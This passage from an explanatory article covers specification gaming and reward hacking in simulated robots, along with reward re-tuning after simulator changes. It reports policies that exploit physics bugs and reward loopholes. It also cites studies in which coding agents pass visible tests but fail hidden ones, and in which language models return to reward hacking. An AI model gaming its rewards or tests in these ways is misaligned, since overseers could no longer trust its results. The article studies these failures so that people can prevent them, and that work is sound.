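In user studies with grid maps and a robot arm, people took 51.4% less time this way than when tuning one reward for all environments. Regret in new environments, the true reward lost compared with the best behaviour, was 69.8% lower. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

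Re-tuning usually overwrites the old weights, which discards this kind of evidence. If the engineer in the speed-against-effort example kept both weights and noted the damping for each, a colleague could see that the product $wk$ had stayed the same. That would suggest the engineer had tuned for speed rather than to keep the motors cool.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, also treat each revision of a reward as evidence. Their software proposes the next environment for the designer to check, based on which one is predicted to reveal the most about the true objective. In a simplified driving task, this uncovered harder test cases and improved the car's behaviour sooner. However, they varied the driving scenes and assumed the model of the world was correct, so they didn't test the method on errors in simulated physics.

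### The case for a documented penalty

Someone has to encode the fact that a robot's knees break, and a penalty may be the easiest way to do it. Ségas and colleagues needed two recordings of over four hours each to fit their heat model, and more than 20 further runs to select and test it. A realistic model of gear breakage would probably also take considerable work, whereas a torque penalty takes a few lines of code. Even the heat model influences the policy only through a reward term.

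Knowledge about a robot's hardware is still specific to that robot when it is moved out of the reward. Menlo limits joints to about 90% of their range during training, and Haarnoja and colleagues restrict the commands for each joint. Someone could copy these settings to the wrong robot as easily as they could copy a reward weight.

*Inverse Reward Design* also cites earlier work that found the best training reward for a limited learner can differ from the true objective. So a penalty that doesn't directly express what the designer wants is not necessarily a mistake.

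Such a penalty is easier to update if the paper explains how it was set. *SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids to fall with less damage, takes each joint's force threshold from its load capacity in the hardware specifications, so an engineer with a new robot would know where to look up the new number. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) instead cites a problem in earlier training runs. Its quadruped's policy had briefly hit the joint limits, so the researchers gave the joint-limit penalty a large weight. The next engineer would know what to check before lowering that weight, though not why the researchers chose that exact number.

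Removing a reward term without such a check can be risky. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) compared a humanoid's full reward with versions that lacked either the foot-height or the stumble term. With either term removed, the robot stepped faster and hit the ground with spikes of force that could damage it.

There is less evidence of harm from leaving an outdated fix in place. None of these studies moved a hardware-specific fix to a new robot or simulator and measured the effect. The closest case, described by Ségas and colleagues, is a quadruped that Qian and colleagues trained with a temperature penalty. The penalty let it carry 3 kilograms for 27 minutes instead of 7, but the robot tended to walk cautiously even when its motors were cool, which made it worse on slopes and stairs. The fix wasn't outdated, since the penalty was meant for this robot, but the same caution would nearly always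 be unnecessary on a better-cooled robot whose motors rarely got hot.

*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by training two policies. One learns to walk normally, and the other learns to adjust the first policy's commands according to motor temperatures. An engineer who later installed motors that stayed cool might be able to remove the second policy and keep the first.

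## Simulated walkers that gamed their rewards

Qian and colleagues' quadruped became overcautious as a side effect of a sensible penalty, but it still performed its task. Other simulated robots have earned high scores without attempting the intended task.

Most of the well-known cases date from the 1990s and 2000s, and they usually involve evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm tests a population of controllers, sometimes each with a different body, copies the highest scorers with random changes, and repeats. The fitness function, which computes the score, plays the same role as a reward function.

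*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of unexpected results from this field. Karl Sims, Peter Krcah and Nick Cheney, whose creatures appear below, are among its authors, so these accounts are first-hand. But the organisers chose the "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such results occur.

### Errors in the simulated physics

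In 1994, Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network driving the joints. He scored swimmers by how fast they travelled through simulated water. Some reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. This worked because his simulator first computed motion with Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step, so errors build up when something moves fast.

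A weight bouncing on a spring shows why twitching pays off. If the weight bounces $f$ times a second and the time step is $h$, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

$$1+(2\pi f h)^2 .$$

With a time step of one millisecond, a simulated weight that bounces on a spring once a second gains about 4% in energy each second. A weight that bounces ten times a second has about 50 times its original energy after one second. A real weight on a spring would gain no energy. A simulated creature that shakes a small part of its body quickly can likewise gain energy that its muscles never supplied.

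Sims's finished simulator used a more accurate method, which estimates its error and adapts the step length. He also had to repair the collision code. He scored jumpers by the height their lowest part reached, and some creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, triggering an error that threw them into the air. After the repairs, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

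Sims warned at the time that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical one. His web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* mentions a reel of "bloopers" that shows some of the cheating.

Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem when they evolved soft robots, built from small cells, to move across the ground. To save computation, their simulator estimated how short its time steps had to be. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the physics engine pushed them back out. These pushes added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

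The longer the simulator's time step, the further a cell can sink into the ground before the simulator detects the contact. A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 millimetre in a one-millisecond step and 10 millimetres in a ten-millisecond step. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the energy it adds grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can add up to a hundred times as much. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated. In most robot training the body is fixed, so a policy can't change the time step by altering the body. But an engineer who lengthens the time step to save computing time could make the same exploit possible.

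In NERO, a video game released in 2005, players trained simulated robots to get around obstacles, and could place walls for practice. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the game engine and fixed it, after which the robots walked around the walls.

An example from outside walking shows how an exploit can produce a false sensor reading. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The controller had to brake the aircraft quickly but gently, and the score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, which looked suspicious. The evolutionary algorithm had no apparent bugs, so the fault was probably in the simulator. Some controllers were braking so hard that the force became too large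 for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score.

Ant's contact forces also read zero after the MuJoCo upgrade, regardless of the ant's behavior. In Feldt's simulator, by contrast, the zero appeared only when a controller braked with enormous force, and the algorithm selected controllers that braked this way.

The walker that hooked its legs together and slid is a more recent but thinly documented case from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by Code Bullet. Krakovna and colleagues' article for DeepMind describes it in one sentence, without giving the reward or the error in the physics. Correcting one simulator parameter might have been enough if the ground had too little friction, but the engine itself would have needed repair if the collision code let the legs lock together in an impossible way.

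### Loopholes in the reward

Sims's first walking creatures gamed their reward without exploiting a physics error. He wanted them to crawl or walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. They grew tall and rigid and fell over instead of growing useful limbs. Some added a somersault to travel farther.

A tall body can gain average speed just by falling over. When a 10-metre tower topples, in simulation or in reality, its centre of mass moves about 5 metres sideways. Over a ten-second test, that is an average speed of 0.5 metres per second, even if the tower lies still for most of it.

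Sims fixed this without changing the formula for the score. Before each test, he ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. Scoring started only after that, so tall creatures could no longer turn their height into speed. For swimmers, he gave more weight to speeds late in the test, so that a single push at the start would earn less than continued swimming.

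Krcah instead changed the score, which opened another loophole. He wanted creatures that jumped high, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally the highest-scoring creature was a tall tower that didn't move.

Krcah then scored each creature by how far its originally lowest block rose from the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new winners scored nearly ten times as high as before, which looked like a great success. When he watched them, he saw creatures made of a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole high into the air, earning their scores by turning upside down instead of jumping.

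Sims and Krcah used different simulators and different scores, but in both cases tall bodies won by exploiting their starting height. Switching simulators would not have fixed this problem for either of them.

Shaping rewards, which give a learner credit for progress, can create another kind of loophole. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The case became well known because the bicycle rode in circles when the learner was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalized for moving away from it.

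If the goal is 1,000 metres away and each metre gained earns one point, riding straight there earns 1,000 points. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets about 60 metres closer during half of each lap and 60 metres farther away during the other half. If the reward doesn't subtract the metres lost, each lap earns about 60 points, and after 17 laps the bicycle has earned more than it would have by reaching the goal. The flaw is in the definition of the reward, so even a perfect simulation of a bicycle would give the same result.

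Taking away a point for every metre lost would reduce the value of a lap to zero. Potential-based shaping does this in general. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

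The total depends only on where and when the bicycle ends up, not on the route. DeepMind's article gives another example in which the shaping lacked this property. A simulated racing boat received a reward for each green block it hit along the course, so the best policy was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

In 2018, Alex Irpan described a HalfCheetah that ran on its back, and Mania and colleagues reported odd gaits in Humanoid. Both are standard MuJoCo bodies. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty on effort, so running upside down earns as much as running upright at the same speed and effort. Humanoid's reward depends on the height of the torso, but not on how the legs move or which way the body faces.

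These rewards are less seriously flawed than the bicycle's, which scored riding in circles higher than reaching the goal. Nothing in HalfCheetah's reward favours running upside down. An upright run may well score higher, and the algorithm may have learned the upside-down run first. A designer who wants an upright run could end the episode when the body turns over, or add a reward term for staying upright.

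### A comparison of automatic reward design

Language-model methods such as Eureka might close some of these loopholes by revising the reward after each round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares several of these methods. Its benchmark, BIRD, runs each method through the same loop of writing rewards, training policies, judging the results and revising the rewards.

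BIRD includes 14 published methods, and the researchers compared six of them, including Eureka. REvolve keeps several groups of rewards and combines or alters them. RF-Agent searches a tree of earlier attempts, R* swaps components between rewards and refits their numbers, and CARD revises one reward at a time. These four and Eureka are supervised, which here means the search may use the benchmark's own measure of success. The sixth, RDA, is unsupervised. It shows images of the trained robot to a vision-language model, which rates how well the robot completed the task.

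The tests covered 21 tasks: ten Meta-World tasks with a robot arm, five MuJoCo tasks with bodies such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, four Assistax tasks in which an arm assists a person, and two HumanoidBench tasks with a humanoid. A typical search had five rounds of eight rewards, so it trained 40 policies. CARD trained only about a tenth as much. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward without seeing the reference reward supplied with each task, and it also judged the images for RDA.

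REvolve did best in every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. The researchers found no consistent, clear differences among the others. They also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
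- including the last four turns of the conversation

The researchers then built a new method by changing RDA step by step, testing 24 versions on four robot-arm tasks. The last version, ERA-U, beat RDA on those tasks by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. A supervised version, ERA-S, differs only in ranking rewards with the reference reward instead of the vision model's ratings. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and the order stayed the same when the researchers excluded every task used during development.

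Extra rounds of revision brought diminishing returns. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. They also measured the distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. A distance of 0 means that both favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. For the robot-arm tasks, most methods started at about 0.2 and moved slightly further away over five rounds, even though the robot's performance improved. A smaller distance didn't predict a better policy.

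### What the raters saw

High scores did not always mean good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched 257 short clips of trained policies and rated them for completion (whether the robot had done the task) and, for most tasks, naturalness (whether it had done the task the way they expected). The interface hid which method had produced each clip.

| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human completion rating | Rank correlation |
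|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, the humanoid had to walk in one task and crawl through a tunnel in another. The reference reward for walking multiplies scores for being upright, moving at about 1 metre per second and using little effort. The crawling reward replaces the upright score with scores for keeping low and staying in the tunnel. As the paper describes them, neither reward includes a term for how the legs should move.

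Of 67 policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. The clips show humanoids flailing frantically. Raters gave the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of the 73 HumanoidBench ratings, and they were highly confident in every one.

HumanoidBench counts a total reward of 700 as success, and the study rates each clip against that figure, so the 75% threshold would be a total of 525. Some of the nine policies may therefore have fallen short of 700, but they still show that a policy can earn most of the reward without a normal gait.

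The strange gaits might also have been a quirk of the learning algorithm. To test this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. Since no learning was involved, this shows that the loophole is in the reward, but not that hopping earns more than walking. A good walk might score just as high or higher, in which case the gait depends on training, as it does with HalfCheetah's reward.

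A separate evaluation metric would detect only one of these tricks. The study's measure for walking is average forward speed, which would be close to zero for a robot that rocks in place. But a robot that hops along the course facing backwards could still score well unless the metric also included the direction the robot faces.

An Assistax policy for scratching a person's itch shows that such behaviour can be dangerous. The policy scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It did poorly on another Assistax reward, which is meant to represent the patient's preferences.

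Both raters were co-authors who knew the study's purpose, so their judgements may not match other people's. They agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54, on 17 shared clips) than about completion (0.83, on 24). The researchers acknowledge that the study is small but expect most people to agree that the humanoids' movements were unnatural. The near-unanimous ratings on HumanoidBench support this. The finding of unnatural movement is much weaker on the arm tasks, where the raters were often unsure. An unusual arm movement may be acceptable if it completes the task.

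No method achieved consistently successful and natural behaviour on HumanoidBench or Assistax, including RDA and ERA-U, which keep the reference reward out of the search and rely on the vision model's ratings. Contact force and forward speed are hard to judge from images. Camera angles also sometimes hid the important part of the scene, which the researchers noticed only when people inspected the clips. The vision model was least accurate on high-scoring policies, which a search is most likely to keep. Its ratings of these policies differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

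The researchers suspect that stronger language models will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They used the same models throughout, so they did not test this.

### What better physics can fix

Accurate physics would end the twitching swimmers' advantage, because shaking a small body part would no longer create energy. The vibrating soft robots and the wall-climbing robots would lose their advantage too. None of these fixes requires changing the score. The falling towers, the pole-vaulting jumpers and the circling bicycle would keep their high scores, because everything they do is physically possible. A real humanoid with strong enough legs could also hop backwards.

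But fixing one physics error may leave others that the next policy can exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe a project by William Punch and a group of physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model didn't forbid. They corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

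An engineer can also suppress a simulator exploit by changing the reward. A penalty on fast joint movement would have discouraged Sims's swimmers from twitching, even with Euler's method. But the penalty would be a workaround for one simulator, and in a more accurate one it might only make good swimmers slower. Improving the simulator, however, doesn't fix a flawed reward. If an engineer improves the contact or motor model for a humanoid that hops backwards, its movement will become more realistic, but it will still hop backwards because the reward has no term for the direction the robot faces.

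## When re-tuning makes gaming more or less likely

More accurate physics would not by itself stop a humanoid from hopping backwards, but engineers seldom change only the physics. If the robot no longer walks in the new simulator, they also adjust the reward. Whether this makes specification gaming more likely depends largely on which behaviours the old reward weights ruled out, which the engineer may not know.

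### Three behaviours and one weight

An invented example shows how a sensible adjustment can go wrong. A simulated robot can walk, stand still, or use an exploit, such as sliding along on rapidly vibrating feet. Its reward is a score for tracking the commanded speed, minus a weight $w$ times the number of penalty units for effort. Walking earns 0.9 for tracking and incurs 2 penalty units. The exploit earns 1.0 and incurs 5 units, and standing still earns 0.4 and incurs none. Walking scores higher than the exploit if

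$$0.9-2w>1.0-5w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w>0.033,$$

and higher than standing still if

$$0.9-2w>0.4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w<0.25 .$$

The engineer has chosen 0.1, well inside this range. Then a correction to the simulated joints adds 4 units to any behaviour that involves moving, so walking now incurs 6 units and the exploit 9. The lower limit stays at 0.033, because the exploit still incurs 3 units more than walking. The upper limit falls to $0.5/6=0.083$, below the chosen weight of 0.1.

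| Behaviour | Old simulator, weight 0.1 | New simulator, weight 0.1 | New simulator, weight 0.05 | New simulator, weight 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Exploit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Standing still | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

After retraining, the robot stands still. The engineer correctly concludes that the effort penalty is too high. Halving its weight to 0.05 would restore walking, but cutting it to 0.02 makes the exploit the highest-reward behaviour. The engineer would not see the mistake in the training log, because both the tracking score and the total reward are higher at 0.02 than at 0.05.

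At a weight of 0.02, this exploit would have scored highest in the old simulator too (0.90 against 0.86 for walking), so the new physics did not create it. The old weight had been blocking it, perhaps without anyone noticing.

The outcome also depends on how the simulator correction changes the penalties. If it had doubled every penalty instead of adding 4 units, both limits would have halved, and halving the weight would have restored all the old scores. If it had added 13 units, no weight would have made walking the best behaviour, and the engineer would have needed a different reward term.

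### Three routes to more gaming

Re-tuning can make gaming more likely by weakening a penalty that had been blocking an exploit, as in the example. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, recount a hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. An engineer would probably recognise the purpose of that penalty, but would find it harder to recognise that a term labelled "smoothness" was also preventing a robot from sliding on vibrating feet.

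A penalty can also stop working because its measurement is always zero, as Ant's contact forces were after the MuJoCo upgrade. In the invented example, the exploit would then score 1.0 and walking 0.9, no matter how much the engineer raised the penalty's weight. Re-tuning makes the problem worse if the engineer strengthens the tracking reward, which favours the exploit, or deletes the penalty because it seems to have no effect.

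The remaining route is repeated selection. Suppose each new version of a reward has a 5% chance of producing an exploit that beats normal walking on the one score the engineer looks at. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of two dozen versions does so is

$$1-0.95^{24}\approx 0.71 .$$

An engineer who always keeps the highest-scoring version would then probably keep an exploit. Real versions are not independent, since each is usually an edit of the last, and engineers also watch the robot. But participants in Booth and colleagues' study often overfitted their rewards to one learning algorithm after about four attempts, so selection can cause problems even with few attempts.

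Even if an exploit would score highest, a policy learns it only if it finds it during training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated arm that had to reach a target within 50 steps. The researchers added a bonus of 50 for keeping the tip of the arm in one small region for 15 consecutive steps. Random movements were very unlikely to earn the bonus. But if any training episode happened to place the target inside the region, the learning algorithm consistently found the bonus and ended up worse at the original task than a learner without it. This experiment changed the reward and kept the physics the same, but a new range of terrains or starting poses could similarly lead a walking robot's policy to an exploit that already existed.

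### A theorem about unhackable rewards

An engineer might hope to find a reward that is simpler than the true objective but can't be gamed. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how demanding that is. They call two rewards hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

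where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward is 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it is unhackable with respect to the owner's values, because it never gives a higher score to a set of rooms that the owner values less. If the reward covers only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the two rooms.

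Small differences in value can also determine whether rewards are hackable. Suppose the robot receives 1 for each room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. These rewards are unhackable. If the owner instead values the kitchen at 3, they become hackable, because the robot earns more for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen (2 against 1), while the owner values the kitchen more than the other two rooms combined (3 against 2.5).

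In these examples, the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. The main theorem applies, in any environment, to sets of policies that contain an open set, which is roughly a region where every small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the region. On such a set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial are equivalent. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank those policies in the same order.

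In the cleaning robot example, the reward that ignores the kitchen was unhackable, but it becomes hackable relative to the owner's reward once the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time then earns 0.5 under the robot's reward, and cleaning the kitchen every time earns 0. The owner values them at 0.5 and 1, so the two rewards rank them in opposite orders.

The theorem applies to the set of all stationary policies, meaning those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It also applies to the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, so ignoring bad policies doesn't help. But for a finite set of policies in which at least two visit states and actions differently, every reward can be paired with a non-trivial one so that the two are unhackable but not equivalent.

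So nearly any training reward is hackable with respect to what the engineer wants, both before and after re-tuning. The theorem therefore can't show that the new weights are more dangerous. It does imply that any change of weights that alters the ranking at all will reverse the order of some policies, unless one of the rewards is trivial. Re-tuning is usually meant to do this. In the example, the engineer wanted to reverse the order of walking and standing still, but the cut to 0.02 also reversed the order of walking and the exploit.

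Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every misranked pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. Their proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, which a walking robot doesn't have. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable reward clearly too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition would first require the training reward to be a reasonable stand-in for the true one, then set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking.

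Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), whose result Skalse and colleagues discuss, show that optimising a reward that leaves out some of the features that matter can make the true reward arbitrarily low. This is closer to the case of a penalty that is always zero. However, the proof assumes diminishing returns and features that compete for limited resources, which may not describe a given robot.

### Nine deliberately flawed rewards

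Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards to find out how often such rewards cause problems in practice. They trained policies on each one and scored the results with a separate true reward. The four simulated environments were road traffic, a city's response to COVID, blood-sugar control for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid.

| Type of flaw | Meaning | Rewards tested | True reward fell as policies grew more capable |
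|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | right quantities, wrong relative weights | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | a different quantity stands in for the intended one | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | the quantity covers too small an area or period | 1 | 1 |

The researchers mainly varied the size of the policy's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell abruptly at some size, as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

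In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average commute, but the training reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the others didn't have to slow down. With 20 cars, for example, merging might slow them all from 30 to 28 metres per second. If one car stops instead and the other 19 keep driving at 30, the average is 28.5, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

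Changing a reward's weights most resembles misweighting, where only one of the four rewards tested caused the true reward to fall. This is mildly reassuring for engineers who change the weights but not the terms. But four rewards are very few, and the count depends on how one measures capability. In Riverraid, a reward that penalised jerky movement too little caused no fall as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose and then declined.

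A simulator change can affect how thoroughly the algorithm searches for high rewards. A faster physics engine allows more training steps in the same time, and a shorter control step lets a robot correct its movements more often. Pan and colleagues give the similar example of a car that adjusts its course every millisecond instead of every second. When they tested a traffic policy with more precise accelerations, the training reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. A re-tuned reward that was harmless in a slow, coarse simulator might therefore cause gaming in a faster, more precise one.

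A possible example comes from locomotion. Skalse and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2021) in which improved optimisation led HalfCheetah to start cartwheeling. It scored so far above earlier policies that it broke the simulator.

In most of Pan and colleagues' cases, the training reward and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, even where gaming occurred, so a high correlation offered little protection. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies from early in training. An engineer who checks re-tuned weights only on recordings of old gaits could therefore be misled, because the new policy may behave in ways that those recordings don't contain.

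Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, on an accuracy measure where 50% is chance. The method would be even harder to use after a simulator change, because a good new gait may also differ a lot from the trusted old one.

### Capability and scarce rewards in language models

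Later studies of language models complicate the link between capability and gaming. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests and also scored their programs on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, but never zero.

Pan and colleagues found the opposite trend. One likely reason is that a coding agent can read the specification and work out what its author meant, and a stronger model may do this better. The policies discussed here learn only from the reward. Pan and colleagues' agents learned the same way, so those results are probably the better guide for walking robots.

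In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), language models that had begun to solve problems legitimately sometimes returned to hacking, and the researchers suspected that honest solutions were earning too little reward. They limited how many correct answers could count at each training step, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner the two models they tested returned to hacking. With easier problems, one model never returned to hacking, but the other, which solved fewer problems correctly, still did. Added joint friction similarly makes honest rewards scarcer by lowering the total reward for walking, but it doesn't necessarily favour an exploit. In the invented example, the friction penalised the exploit just as much, and the robot stood still.

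The training settings also affect when gaming begins. *SimHack* (2026) predicts the onset of reward hacking before the full training run, and its predictions captured how the onset shifted with model size, learning rate, prompt order and the number of attempts per prompt. If the same holds for robots, an engineer who changes the learning settings along with the simulator can't safely assume that an exploit that never appeared before still won't appear.

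### How often machine-written rewards lead to gaming

Few studies report how often gaming happens in robotics. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does so for rewards written by two language-model methods, Eureka and URDP. Both have a language model write the reward terms, but URDP adds a statistical search to help set their weights. The rewards covered 20 tasks for simulated robot hands, such as lifting a pot or opening scissors.

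| Result of training | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming: high reward, but the task fails | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Collapse: reward and success both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |

In the scissors task, the language model rewarded the hands for having the scissors open, so the hands held the scissors slightly open and kept collecting reward without finishing the task. In the pot task, a reward for lifting speed was so noisy that the policy learned nothing.

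These percentages come from manipulation tasks, so they can't be applied to walking. They also describe newly written rewards, not rewards re-tuned after a simulator change. Still, collapse was at least twice as common as gaming with both methods. An engineer is also much more likely to notice collapse and re-tune again, because the robot does nothing, whereas a robot that games its reward produces a training curve that looks good.

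Eureka's separate evaluation metric would normally filter out the rewards that lead to gaming, but it can't do so if a policy can game the metric too, as the flailing humanoids did in the BIRD study.

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent both problems by leaving out reward terms that don't causally affect success. They trained policies under many sets of weights, estimated which terms mattered, and gave the language model the resulting map. To check the new rewards, they recorded people steering a real robot through successful and failed attempts at three tasks. The new rewards scored a successful attempt above a failed one in about 96% of pairs, compared with about 54% for rewards written without the map. However, the test used recordings of people, so it can't show whether a policy trained on these rewards would find an exploit that no person would try.

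### Re-tuning that removes exploits

Much re-tuning aims to stop bad behaviour, and it often works. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, a quadruped running earlier versions of its policy scraped its calves along the ground when it walked backwards. The researchers added penalties for thigh and calf contact, which stopped the scraping and made the robot more stable.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recommends revising the reward when the reward is at fault and fixing the environment when the environment has a bug, although the two overlap. A simulator change can itself fix the environment. Suppose the invented robot's sliding depended on an error in the simulated friction, and the new simulator corrects that error. If sliding then earns only 0.3 for tracking, walking is the best behaviour at any weight below 0.083, and cutting the weight to 0.02 does no harm.

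How precisely the engineer edits the reward also affects the risk of gaming. Changing a shared penalty weight affects every behaviour that incurs the penalty. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead leaves the original reward in place and learns a correction to add to it. The method trains a policy on the current reward, and a person judges whether that policy or a reference policy, which can be mediocre, behaves better. The method then adjusts the correction, mainly by lowering the reward for steps that the original had overrated, and repeats the process.

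At a weight of 0.02 in the new simulator, subtracting 0.1 from the reward only on steps that involve sliding would lower the exploit's reward from 0.82 to 0.72. Walking would stay at 0.78 and standing still at 0.40, so walking would be best by a wider margin than at a weight of 0.05.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that correcting a few kinds of steps may be enough to repair a badly flawed reward. On a set of tasks that includes Pan and colleagues' environments, the Hatgis-Kessell method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer preference comparisons to learn good policies. A computer model supplied the preferences, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles people's mistakes.

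Re-tuning also benefits from tests on the physical robot, where a policy that relies on a physics error will usually fail. Haarnoja and colleagues added their upright reward because the real soccer robot often fell, and the policy trained without DrEureka's safety instructions failed on the real quadruped. But a hardware test won't expose a loophole that is physically possible, such as hopping backwards.

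### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to measure gaming before and after a change of physics simulator, with or without re-tuning. Three experiments come close. The lava experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* changed the terrain and left the reward weights alone. *PhySA* compared two physics engines but measured only the smoothness of the motion. Yang and colleagues applied their map of useful reward terms to three tasks in a different physics engine, but they also changed the robots and tasks, and they reported success rates (64 to 89%) rather than gaming.

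A proper test would train the same robot in both simulators with both sets of weights, many times each, and have people judge the gaits without knowing which simulator or weights produced them. Running the new weights in the old simulator would separate the effect of the weights from that of the physics. In the invented example, the exploit scores highest in both simulators at a weight of 0.02 and in neither at 0.1, so the test would correctly identify the re-tuning as the cause.

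## Ways to reduce the need for re-tuning

When an inaccurate simulator makes a policy misbehave on the robot, engineers usually keep adjusting the reward until it has little to do with physical quantities such as efficiency (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025, *Towards bridging the gap*). One alternative is to correct the simulator before changing the reward. Another is to build the reward from quantities that keep their meaning when the simulator changes. PACE, a method Bjelonic and colleagues developed at ETH Zurich, does both.

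### Fitting the joints in the air

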